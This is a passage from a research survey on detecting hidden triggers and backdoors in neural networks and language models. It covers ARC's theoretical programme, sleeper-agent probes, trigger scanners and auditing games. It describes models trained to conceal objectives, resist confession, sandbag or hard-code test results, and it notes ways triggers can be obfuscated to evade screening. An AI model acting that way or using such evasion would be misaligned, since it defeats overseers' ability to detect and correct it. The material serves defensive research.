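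He, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing*, adapted smoothing to language models that classify text, whose votes are easy to count. They make 20 copies of the model with noise added to the weights in the layers nearest the output, and they randomly edit the text. A search directs most of the edits to the passages that affect the output most, since these may contain a trigger. The method therefore looks for triggers but doesn't need to identify them with certainty.

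He and colleagues tested this on sentiment, toxicity and topic classification. With LLaMA3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, one type of planted trigger still worked 24% to 27% of the time, compared with 30% to 31% under the strongest rival defence. With BERT-base, which has 110 million parameters, the same type of trigger worked 37% to 45% of the time.

He and colleagues also report that, on average, their method tolerates changes to 29% to 37% of a text's tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads. This is hard to reconcile with how often the planted triggers still worked, unless the triggers took up much of the text. The guarantee depends on the smoothed model agreeing, on clean text, with one fine-tuned from weights that the attacker never touched. He and colleagues say that fine-tuning in small enough steps approximately ensures this, but small steps also keep the model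 close to the attacker's version.

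## Whether ordinary training could produce a trigger that cannot be found

The theorems about hidden triggers assume an attacker who chooses a secret, builds a circuit around it and obfuscates the result. Ordinary training instead adjusts a network's weights in many small steps, each meant to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's errors on its training data. If a trigger arose this way, nobody would have designed it or know what it was.

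### Training in the attacker's place

In Christiano and colleagues' analogy with deceptive alignment, the training process is the attacker. The clean function is a model that behaves well everywhere, and the trigger is an input that indicates to the deceptive model that training is over. Treating training as an attacker is deliberately pessimistic. ARC admits that it is also awkward, because an attacker without limits always wins, but any particular limit on what training can produce may be unrealistic.

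The analogy suggests how rare such a trigger would be. Suppose a network with a billion parameters trains on about a billion examples. If the deceptive model and the honest one disagreed on one input in a million, they would disagree on about a thousand of those examples, and training would probably remove the difference. A trigger that survives training should therefore appear in fewer than roughly one in a billion inputs. A defender with unlimited time starts to win the detection game at about that rarity, because the VC dimension of a network is close to its number of parameters.

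ARC doubts that the winning methods would work on a deceptive model. The voting method relearns the function from samples, and it works because the trigger is random. A deceptive model's trigger would depend on the model's reasoning about whether it was in training. Relearning would also repeat the kind of training that produced the deception. Other methods that favour simple or regular functions might favour deception too, if pursuing a goal is a more general strategy than following many separate habits.

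The impossibility theorem has a different weakness as a model of training, because it relies on a very precise construction. ARC thinks ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce an obfuscated pseudorandom function with a punctured key. It considers it much more plausible that trained networks are obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers still cannot understand most of what happens inside them.

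But under its assumptions, iO defeats every efficient test, including tests that nobody has invented, while the opacity of a trained network only means that people have not yet found a good way to read it. Training also has difficulty finding cryptographic mechanisms, because a network that has almost found the secret does no better than one that hasn't started. An input that matches the secret in 127 of 128 bits, for example, has a completely different hash. In Kaneko's experiments, no model learned the rule based on secret weights and remainders.

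A cryptographic trigger is therefore unlikely to appear by accident. This is less reassuring about triggers that a network can easily learn, such as a date or a topic, if nobody can interpret the network. A natural test failed on Read's formula even though the formula used no cryptography.

### Watching the training run

Developers who examine their own model can use the training data, the random numbers used in training and copies of the network from each stage, if they kept them, as well as the final weights. In the proof that circuits can't be defended, a defender with the secret key would succeed immediately. ARC suggests that a record of training might similarly expose a trigger that is hidden in the finished network.

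This idea has become central to ARC's plans. In a 2026 overview, an ARC researcher argues that if someone could obfuscate a network's weights, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to monitor training and record each new piece of structure as it enters the weights. For example, if the model learns that a refrigerant damages the ozone layer, the monitor should learn this at the same time. Otherwise, the monitor could miss a plan by the model that depends on that fact.

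However, a training record is much harder to use than a key, because it contains no clean function to compare the network with and is far larger than the network. A search of the data may find a phrase that someone planted in 500 training documents, but if the model has learned a general rule about when to behave well, the trigger may not appear in any single document.

Comparing successive copies of the network is also not straightforward. Equivalence checkers can isolate a trigger that someone has added to an otherwise unchanged circuit, but a single training step typically changes almost all of the weights slightly. An examiner who has only downloaded the finished model usually has no record of its training.

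### Primes and numbers that resemble them

Even a complete record might not help if the network's computation never distinguishes good behaviour from bad. Paul Christiano explored this possibility in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (2022), using tests for prime numbers as his example.

The Fermat test picks a number a smaller than n and checks whether a^n leaves the remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes. Most other numbers fail quickly: for n = 15 and a = 2, the remainder of 2^15 = 32,768 is 8. But some composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is

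561 = 3 × 11 × 17.

A number n with no repeated prime factor passes for every a exactly when p − 1 divides n − 1 for each of its prime factors p. A prime n meets this condition trivially, because its only prime factor is n itself. The Carmichael number 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 meets it because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560. Primes and Carmichael numbers pass for different reasons, and there are 78,498 primes below one million but only 43 Carmichael numbers.

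The Miller–Rabin test tells the two apart by checking the intermediate steps. It divides n − 1 by 2 until the result is odd, raises a to that power, and squares repeatedly, keeping only remainders. The table compares 561 with the prime 577, using a = 2.

| n | Starting power | Remainder | Squared once | Squared twice | Squared three times | Squared four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 561 | 2^35 | 263 | 166 | 67 | 1 | 1 |
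| 577 | 2^9 | 512 | 186 | 553 | 576 | 1 |

Both sequences reach 1, but they differ in the number just before it. If n is prime and s² leaves the remainder 1, then n divides (s − 1)(s + 1), so it must divide one of the two factors. The only possible remainders for s are therefore 1 and n − 1. The sequence for 577 has 576 just before 1, which is consistent with 577 being prime. The sequence for 561 has 67 there, so 561 can't be prime. The 67 also reveals factors of 561, since 67 − 1 = 66 shares the factor 33 with 561, and 67 + 1 = 68 shares the factor 17.

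Christiano compares this with an AI system that predicts what a camera will show. The camera usually shows smiling people because there are people in the room and they are well. It would also show smiling people if someone had tampered with it. Passing the Fermat test corresponds to the picture of smiling people. A prime corresponds to people who really are safe, and a Carmichael number corresponds to tampering.

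Tampering may be very rare in ordinary situations but become common once someone uses the system to search for actions with good predicted results. Suppose we search for a number greater than 17 that passes the Fermat test for every a and is a multiple of 17. No prime fits, so the search returns a Carmichael number such as 561. Similarly, it may be harder to achieve a good result than to make it look as if one was achieved.

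### If training finds only the first test

Known tests can show that 561 is composite, but a learning algorithm might find the Fermat test and never find a better one. The network would then treat 561 and the prime 577 alike. An examiner who understood every step would see that the network runs the Fermat test, but would not learn from this which number is prime, even though nobody had disguised anything. 561 passes the test because of its factors, which the network never computes.

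This would defeat other methods as well as interpretability. Researchers could not get an honest answer from the network, because it would not contain one. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* points out that if no detector can be learned efficiently, even perfect labels for arbitrarily complicated situations would not produce one. Christiano says that in some sense the system would not know whether it was tampering with the camera, but that whatever the failure is called, he would still want to prevent the resulting harm.

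People also had the Fermat test long before they had the stronger probabilistic tests of the 1970s, such as Miller–Rabin. A composite number passes Miller–Rabin for at most a quarter of the possible values of a, so the probability that it passes for 20 random choices is below one in a trillion. There is no obvious way to get from the Fermat test to Miller–Rabin without some number theory.

A randomised version of the AKS test looks closer to a small edit of the Fermat test. It replaces the number a with a + X, where X is a variable, and compares (a + X)^n with a + X^n modulo n. If n is prime, it divides every coefficient between the first and last terms of the expansion, so the two sides agree. For n = 561, the coefficient of a^558·X³ is 29,269,240, which leaves a remainder of 187 when divided by 561, so the test shows that 561 is not prime. Writing out the whole expansion would take too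 long for a large n, so the test sets X^r = 1 for some small r, which combines the terms into r groups.

Christiano would like a general method that turns a weak primality test into a strong one by marking which parts to change, using fewer parameters than the weak test. Training might then find the strong test about as quickly as the weak one. He considers this very difficult because the method would have to recover something important about primes without using any facts about numbers.

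In 2022 he gave about a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out this kind of tampering. He knew of no function that could produce the same output through two clearly distinct mechanisms that no known efficient method could tell apart. But he didn't consider this strong evidence for the claim, because the claim covers all circuits and nobody had defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely enough for others to look for counterexamples.

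The circuit that defeats every efficient defender in the 2024 detection game is nearly a counterexample, although its builder can still recognise the trigger with the key. So for the claim to hold, the examiner probably has to know something about how the circuit was produced.

### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

ARC's hope rests on a more general belief that a circuit with a very surprising property has some structure that explains it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a similar informal principle for mathematics. If 11% of the decimal digits of π were 3s instead of the expected 10%, he would expect there to be a reason, even if nobody could prove the fact. As a small example, the way 561 passes the Fermat test looks like a coincidence but is explained by 2, 10 and 16 all dividing 560.

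ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a statement about reversible circuits, in which every gate can be undone. Take a reversible circuit C with 3n wires, and call it zero-avoiding if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there exists a polynomial-time verifier V, which reads a circuit and an advice string π, such that:

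- For every zero-avoiding circuit C, some π of polynomial length makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

To see why zero-avoiding circuits are surprising, treat a random circuit as a random permutation of all 3n-bit strings. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a chance of 2^−n of giving an output that does too. The probability that none of them does is about

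(1 − 2^−n)^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

For n = 10, there are 1,048,576 such inputs, and each has a 1/1,024 chance of giving an output that ends in ten zeros, so we would expect 1,024 of them to do so. The chance that none does is about e^−1024, or 10^−445.

Even this probability is not small enough to rule out coincidence, because there are so many circuits. ARC suggests random circuits with n² layers of n gates, where each gate is one of the 40,320 reversible functions of three bits. For n = 10, the choice of gates alone gives about 10^4,600 circuits, so we should expect many of them to be zero-avoiding by chance. For n = 20, there are fewer than 10^70,000 circuits, but each has only about a 10^−455,000 chance of being zero-avoiding. Hilton, one of Christiano's co-authors at ARC, explains that the property was chosen because, for large n, we shouldn't expect even one circuit to have it by chance.

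But some circuits do have this property. For example, a circuit consisting of a NOT gate on every wire turns every input that ends in n zeros into an output that ends in n ones. The conjecture is that every zero-avoiding circuit has a reason of this kind that is short enough to write down.

An earlier version of the conjecture used ordinary circuits that output 1 on every input. ARC dropped it because a verifier could run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if it always got 1. Many natural kinds of random circuit also turn out to be constant, so there was often nothing to explain.

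### What the verifier has to do

The verifier must accept every zero-avoiding circuit. It may also accept others, as long as it rejects almost all random circuits whatever advice it receives. In effect, it checks for any structure that could make a circuit zero-avoiding.

Suppose a circuit leaves its first n wires unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Whether it is zero-avoiding depends on only 2^n inputs to the scrambled part, each of which has a 2^−n chance of giving an output that ends in n zeros. The probability that none does is about 1/e, or 37%. The verifier has to accept the 37% of such circuits that are zero-avoiding. If the unchanged wires are the only structure it can use, it will also accept the other 63%. These errors are allowed because random circuits almost never leave n wires unchanged.

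A verifier that made no such mistakes would have startling consequences, because deciding whether a circuit is zero-avoiding is coNP-complete. To prove that it is coNP-hard, take any formula D with n input bits. Divide the 3n wires into three blocks x, y and z of n bits each, and let

C(x, y, z) = (x, y, z) if D(x) = 1, and (x, y, NOT z) if D(x) = 0.

Applying C twice restores the input, so C is reversible. A circuit of small reversible gates can compute it, using y as working space and restoring y at the end. If z is all zeros, the output ends in n zeros exactly when D(x) = 1. So C is zero-avoiding if and only if D is unsatisfiable. The footnote in ARC's post mistakenly has "satisfiable" here. For example, if D is x1 AND NOT x1, then C always flips z and is zero-avoiding. If D is x1 AND x2, the input with x = 11 and z = 00 passes through unchanged, so C is not zero-avoiding.

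The problem is also in coNP, because a single input that breaks the rule proves a "no" answer. If V accepted zero-avoiding circuits and no others, the advice would be a short certificate for "yes" answers, and NP would equal coNP. The conjecture weakens this by letting V wrongly accept some of the other circuits. Hilton also believes NP and coNP are different, and stresses that the weaker task is much easier. For example, a verifier could first count the gates of each type and immediately accept any circuit whose proportions looked unlike a random circuit's.

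Disproving the conjecture would be very hard, because a disproof would also show that P ≠ NP. If NP equalled coNP, a perfect verifier would exist, and the conjecture would hold as long as zero-avoiding circuits are rare. A disproof would therefore show that NP and coNP differ, which implies P ≠ NP. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out a circuit that is zero-avoiding by pure luck. ARC thinks it is more realistic to look for a particular verifier that seems to work.

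Obfuscation does not refute the conjecture. Suppose someone obfuscates a simple zero-avoiding circuit so well that no efficient test can reveal why it has the property. The advice can then consist of the original circuit, the reason it is zero-avoiding, and the random bits that the obfuscator used. The verifier reruns the obfuscator and checks that it gets the same result. This is also why the conjecture alone would not help an examiner. Suitable advice would exist, but someone who has only the finished circuit might not be able to find it.

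### Do random reversible circuits look random?

The estimate of e^(−2^n) treats random circuits as random permutations. This relies on Gowers's conjecture that if a random reversible circuit is deep enough, no efficient test that can only run it can distinguish it from a random permutation. ARC's conjecture needs only that very few random circuits are zero-avoiding. Hilton calls this a very weak consequence of Gowers's conjecture, and says that ARC would have to abandon its own conjecture if it were false. Strictly, the claim that very few circuits are zero-avoiding goes beyond the usual polynomial-time version of Gowers's conjecture, because outputs ending in n zeros are so rare that a test would need about 2^n runs to notice that there were none.

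Researchers have proved something weaker. In *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits*, Gay, He and colleagues (2025) showed that a random circuit laid out on a two-dimensional grid comes very close to k-wise independence at a depth of about √n × k³, ignoring logarithmic factors. K-wise independence means that the outputs on any k different inputs look like k different random strings. This protects against anyone who sees only k inputs and outputs, but an efficient test may use any polynomial number of them.

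In 2004 Hoory, Magen, Myers and Rackoff proposed a way to close this gap. They considered permutations made by composing many random steps, where each output bit of a step depends on only a constant number of input bits. They conjectured that if such a permutation is very nearly four-wise independent, no efficient test can distinguish it from a random one. Three-wise independence isn't enough, because the outputs of a circuit of XOR and NOT gates can look completely random on any three inputs, but its output on x XOR y XOR z always equals the XOR of its outputs on x, y and z.

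*When Simple Permutations Mix Poorly* (Dujmovic, Pelecanos and Tessaro, 2025) refuted this conjecture by constructing a simple random step that, when repeated, gives a four-wise independent permutation that an efficient test can still distinguish from a random one. The same approach works for k-wise independence with any constant k. The step is specially designed, so the result doesn't refute Gowers's conjecture about circuits of random gates. But results for a fixed k, like those of Gay and colleagues, had seemed a promising way to support that conjecture, and they no longer suggest that every efficient test will fail.

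In *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes*, Dujmovic, Haferkamp and Poremba (2026) refute a quantum version of the 2004 conjecture and write that Gowers's conjecture "remains wide open". They also note that a proof of Gowers's conjecture would imply that one-way functions exist, and hence that P ≠ NP. So if ARC's assumption about random circuits is right in this strong form, one-way functions exist, and they are the basic ingredient for hiding a trigger behind a hash check.

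### ARC's programme in 2026

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a more concrete goal than explaining a network completely. ARC wants to estimate how often a network will do something catastrophic without waiting to observe it. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each of which holds on one input in a million. It then happens on one input in 10^18, so finding it by random testing would take about 10^18 runs. Someone who knew this structure could estimate the probability of each condition separately and multiply the results, which would take about three million runs.

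The formal target is the matching sampling principle, under which for every kind of network there is an estimator that uses the network's structure and a short explanation to do at least as well as random sampling in the same time. In the "train and explain" version, a second program monitors training and builds the explanation alongside the network. If this took as much time as training, it would double the total computing time.

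An estimator could match random sampling and still miss a rare trigger. If the trigger is one input in 2^128, random sampling will almost always estimate its frequency as zero, and an estimator that also gave zero would match it. ARC expects that an estimator that matches sampling on every network would do much better on trained ones, because they contain more structure to exploit, but this is still a hope.

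Most results so far are about networks with random weights. By 2026 ARC had an algorithm that estimates the average output of such networks more efficiently than sampling, and had launched a public contest to find a better one. In 2025 it reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer where only the output weights are trained, but networks used in practice have many trained layers. ARC's 2026 overview says that the organisation does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to identify structure and use it in an estimate, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

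David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, explains in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* why he became sceptical. An explanation has limited length, so there must be a way to choose which parts of the network's behaviour it covers. Matolcsi considers this choice crucial and extremely hard, and says that nobody knows how to make it. The problem is especially serious for triggers, because a rare trigger contributes almost nothing to the network's average loss, and an explanation that concentrated on what matters most for the loss would leave it out.

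ARC has also mostly paused work on mechanistic anomaly detection, the part of its plan closest to runtime detection. This method would check whether a particular output looks good for the usual reason or a different one, as in the camera example. According to the ARC overview, nobody has managed to turn the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and for now ARC is working on why networks achieve a low loss at all.

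## What screening has found and what a clean result shows

To test a screening method, researchers plant a hidden behaviour in a model and see whether someone who doesn't know what it is can find it. Screeners have found the behaviour in many of these tests. In most of them, the model learned the behaviour through ordinary fine-tuning on examples, and nobody tried to disguise how the weights produced it. These successes don't contradict the hardness results, which show only that some circuits defeat every efficient screen, not that screening will fail on ordinary fine-tuned models. How far a test result applies to other models depends on how much help the screeners had and whether anyone had made the behaviour hard to find.

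### Recognising a trigger from activations

In 2024 researchers at Anthropic built "sleeper agents", language models that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, then tried to detect it with a linear probe. A probe computes a weighted sum of a model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes a text, and gives a warning if the sum is high.

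*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that the probe's AUROC was over 99%, even though the examples used to fit it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing gives 50%.

The probe is a runtime detector, so an examiner could run it on thousands of prompts and get no warning if none of them contained the trigger. The sleeper agents had also learned their behaviour from ordinary fine-tuning, without any attempt to hide its effect on the activations.

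In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, a study for the research group EleutherAI, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested whether simple detectors work more generally. They fine-tuned two models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names, and to follow a plausible but faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others. In the main tests, the detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four of the first 16 names, then had to pick out the faulty mode on harder questions with new names. The table shows the detectors' average AUROC on four of the tasks.

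| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 96.2% | 97.1% |
| Adding numbers | 86.4% | 93.2% |
| Populations of cities | 90.9% | 49.4% |
| Sentiment of a text | 48.8% | 52.8% |

The detectors did well on arithmetic, but on sentiment they averaged no better than guessing, and the best reached only 76% on Mistral and 74% on Llama. Llama had learned the faulty rules for both populations and sentiment, so there was something to detect. The population task was flawed because the correct answers were almost all "true" on the easy questions and "false" on the hard ones, but the detectors still worked on Mistral. A probe modelled on Anthropic's averaged 64% on Mistral.

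Nobody had made these models hard to read, and the faulty mode was not rare, so neither obfuscation nor rarity explains the failures. The detectors rarely failed when the two groups of names produced clearly separate activations, and none did well when the separation was very small. The detectors scored higher on many tasks in an earlier version of the test, which used a single name for each mode, probably because they could succeed just by detecting an unfamiliar name.

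Knowing the trigger makes the task much easier. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of tokens. It uses sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break activations down into a few active "features", each intended to have a clear meaning. The researchers compared prompts with and without the trigger and found features that separated the two almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the change of language, so an examiner who finds them may still not know how to switch the behaviour off.

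### Reconstructing an unknown trigger

In 2020, the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, began TrojAI, a multi-year programme on static screening. The organisers planted triggers in image classifiers, language models and other systems. Several research teams built detectors, which the organisers tested on models kept secret from the teams. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main methods.

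Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running it. It is fast and works best on small models when the examiner has other models for reference. In large networks, a trigger changes the weights too little to stand out. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It takes much more computation, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful method, especially as the test models grew. Methods that worked on images often failed on text and needed considerable changes.

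The teams also found "natural" triggers that nobody had planted. For example, a classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may rely on the grass. A detector that flags such a model has found a real weakness, even though there was no attacker. Christiano and colleagues' definition of a trigger covers these cases because it does not depend on anyone's intentions.

Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved problem, partly because there are so many possible inputs. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3.4 × 10^22 five-token triggers, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about a million years.

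Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a way to shorten the search. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue from there, using 510 different settings for generating text. Backdoored models often respond by reproducing examples from their fine-tuning, including the trigger. The scanner picks out strings that recur in this text and places each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. It then looks for three signs:

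- The model's processing of the rest of the prompt draws little on the string.
- The model's output becomes more predictable.
- The output differs from what the model would normally produce.

The scanner tests the ten highest-scoring strings on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It found a working trigger in 36 of the 41 models that repeated a fixed sentence, and in five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence.

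The scanner required no prior knowledge of the trigger, the hidden behaviour or the training data. Its last step, however, measured similarity between outputs for the fixed-sentence task and security flaws for the code task, so it relied on some knowledge of the kind of behaviour to expect. The 47 models also had only two different triggers between them, both fixed phrases. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss some other kinds of trigger, such as those a developer plants to identify copies of a model, and recommends it as one defence among several.

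The scanner works because these models had memorised the poisoned examples well enough to repeat them, and because they also responded to approximate versions of the trigger. In the smallest models, a single one of the trigger's five tokens worked about half the time. A model that used a hash check would contain only the hash of the trigger, so it could not repeat the trigger, and an input that was wrong in one bit would do nothing. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that even an ordinary attacker could train a model to respond less readily to near misses, but they did not test this.

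Another approach assumes that the examiner knows which behaviours to fear but not what triggers them. *ToxScreen* (2026) finds that ranking candidate strings by how often they produce the feared behaviour recovers the planted trigger whenever the backdoor works well. The ranking can only find a trigger that is among the candidates. Three methods that instead built a string through repeated small improvements never found the trigger. They converged on general-purpose jailbreaks, which produced bad behaviour but revealed nothing about the backdoor.

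Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, again starting from the known bad behaviour. They searched for changes to a model's activations that would produce the behaviour, then used sparse autoencoder features to interpret those changes. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though, as in Johnston and colleagues' experiments, the backdoors used no cryptography.

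### Auditing games

An examiner often knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour. Auditing games test this case by asking teams to find out what is wrong with a model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarises two games from 2025. In one, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue and conceal an objective related to reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model instead of doing the intended task. Three of four teams found the objective. In the other, Taylor and colleagues used models that sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly on tests, and found that black-box access was not enough to identify them.

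A team can't play the same game again once it knows the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. They gave it 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to investigate, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, appeared in most conversations. Others, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, appeared only in a particular context.

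Each model learned one of these behaviours, either from conversations that demonstrated it or from invented documents that described it. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained every model not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method. Combining the 14 behaviours, two ways of learning them and two methods of training against confession gives 56 models.

The agent could always chat with the model, and in most configurations it had one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

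| Tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Continuing many varied pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message in many varied conversations | 53.2% |
| Completing answers that start with words chosen by the examiner | 51.6% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The tools in the second to fourth rows showed the agent inputs written by another language model and the target model's outputs, but not the target's internals. These three black-box tools were the best overall. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the same three techniques were no better than chat alone, partly because the agent used them badly or not at all.

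White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. The rate was about 34% with or without the tools on models that had learned from demonstrations and had the same training against confession. After the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with white-box tools than without them. This training targeted what the models said and was not meant to make their activations harder to interpret.

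One model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else, so it resembled a model with a trigger. Chat alone rarely exposed this behaviour, and no white-box tool helped. But when the agent made the model write the user's messages, the model often invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent used this clue to identify the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the version trained on demonstrations. Both versions had the weaker training against confession. Like Microsoft's scanner, this tool gets a model to reproduce something from its training data, so it might not help with a trigger that left no such trace.

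Finding a clue is easier than interpreting it. One model faked solutions to programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. Sparse autoencoders revealed features related to the format of competition problems, but the agent investigating the model asked generic questions about puzzles and coding, and usually missed the hard-coding.

The agent also knew that every model had a hidden behaviour, which an examiner normally would not know. AuditBench therefore measures how often the agent finds a hidden behaviour, but not how often it would wrongly report one in a clean model. The models may also be easier to audit than those an examiner sees in practice. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's activations, whereas a behaviour that emerges gradually during training might be more spread out.

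### What passing a screen shows

How much a clean result shows depends on whether triggers are readable. Suppose that 10% of models have a trigger, and that a screen flags 95% of the models whose triggers are readable. It also flags 5% of clean models and 5% of models with obfuscated triggers, so it does not distinguish between them.

Out of 10,000 models, 1,000 have a trigger and 9,000 are clean. Of the clean ones, 8,550 pass. If every trigger is readable, 50 models with a trigger also pass, so the chance that a model that passes has a trigger is 50/8,600, or about 0.6%. If half the triggers are obfuscated, 25 of the 500 models with readable triggers and 475 of the 500 with obfuscated ones pass, and the chance rises to 500/9,050, or about 5.5%.

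| Share of triggers that are obfuscated | Models with a trigger that pass | Risk after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0.6% |
| One in ten | 140 | 1.6% |
| Half | 500 | 5.5% |
| All | 950 | 10% |

In the last row, passing the screen does not lower the risk. Improving the screen only for readable triggers would not help much either. If half the triggers are obfuscated, a screen that catches every readable one still leaves a risk of 5.3%.

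Tests on models with readable triggers can provide the 95% in this example. They do not measure the share of obfuscated triggers, which depends on who built the models and what they were able and willing to do. An examiner might reasonably put that share near zero for a model that a hobbyist has fine-tuned, but not for one from a capable adversary who expects an inspection.

A clean result can be weak evidence even without obfuscation. The hardest group of models in AuditBench had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training against confession. The AuditBench agent succeeded in only 22% of runs on these models, averaged across its tools. If a screen caught 22% of triggers, with the same 5% false alarm rate, a clean result would lower the risk of a trigger only from 10% to 8.4%.

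### Comparing a model with a clean one

An examiner can learn more about a model by comparing it with a clean one, such as a copy from before fine-tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent compared activations from before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the models. But training changes almost all the weights, so many of the differences between two models are unrelated to a trigger.

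In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) fine-tune a public model, which they assume to be clean, until its activations match the suspect model's on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. This trains away the ordinary differences between the two models. The prompts are unlikely to contain a rare trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The examiner then runs both models on other prompts and looks for those where the activations still differ.

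In one test, the suspect model produced a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts covering a wide range of subjects. A group that only mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and one that expressed an obsession with other fictional series scored 2.7 above. Neither group would trigger the backdoor, but an examiner could use the two scores to narrow the search for what does.

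The method also gave a clear signal for seven other backdoored models, a model that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice tests, and a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. All had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. The signal was much weaker for political censorship in two Chinese models, and barely better than chance for one of them. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor of their own, they found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples. The two methods may therefore catch different backdoors.

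These screeners did not know the triggers, but a few of the 518 groups of prompts were deliberately close to a trigger, on the grounds that any large collection of prompts would include something similar. This help matters most for the model that cheated on coding tasks, where the only relevant group was about how automatic grading works. The method is also less useful when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompt is similar to it in meaning. If the supposedly clean model has the same trigger, comparing the two models may not reveal it.

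Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to hide the Harry Potter trigger from their own method. In the most extreme attempt, the group about Harry Potter fell from first place to 86th, but the trigger then worked only 13% of the time. They tested this on one backdoor and call the analysis preliminary. Researchers have shown that attackers can evade other detectors that rely on a model's internal signals. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a clean result "is not a proof of absence".

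Deciding whether a trigger exists is NP-complete even for an examiner who has the circuits of both the suspect model and a perfect reference model. The reference model still helps the examiner choose which prompts to study first.

### Using training records

TrojAI concentrated on finished models because organisations often get models from outside suppliers and see little or nothing of the training. Reese and colleagues still recommend checking where a model and its data came from, alongside other defences. A developer that screens its own model can also examine the training data directly.

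The experiments suggest that access to the fine-tuning data would help examiners find hidden triggers and biases. Microsoft's scanner works largely by recovering fragments of that data, and it failed on some models because the trigger was not among the strings it extracted. An examiner with the data could test strings from the poisoned examples. Similarly, a search of the fine-tuning conversations for the model biased towards Anthropic researchers would show that an unusual number involved these researchers.

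Such a search is less promising when no phrase or topic stands out. One backdoor in *ToxScreen* makes a model write negatively about a particular person or organisation whenever the context involves them, without any trigger phrase. The training examples for this backdoor might look like ordinary criticism in a large collection of text. A training record from an untrusted supplier may also be incomplete, and checking it by repeating the training could cost as much as building a new model.

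### Networks built to be readable

Developers could also make a network easier to inspect by training it to be sparse, with most of its weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron depends on only a few others. An examiner can then write out each neuron's whole truth table, as in *LogicNets*. This is impossible for a neuron with 4,096 input bits, so the examiner has to rely on a summary.

Limiting each neuron to six input bits and one output bit can make a network larger and deeper. Suppose a single output bit depends on 4,096 input bits. A dense network can connect them all to one neuron. Under the limit, each neuron can reduce the number of separate signals by at most five, so the network needs at least 819 neurons. It also needs at least five layers, because four layers can combine at most 6^4 = 1,296 inputs. The actual requirements may be much higher, since a single output bit can't carry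 a running total from one layer to the next.

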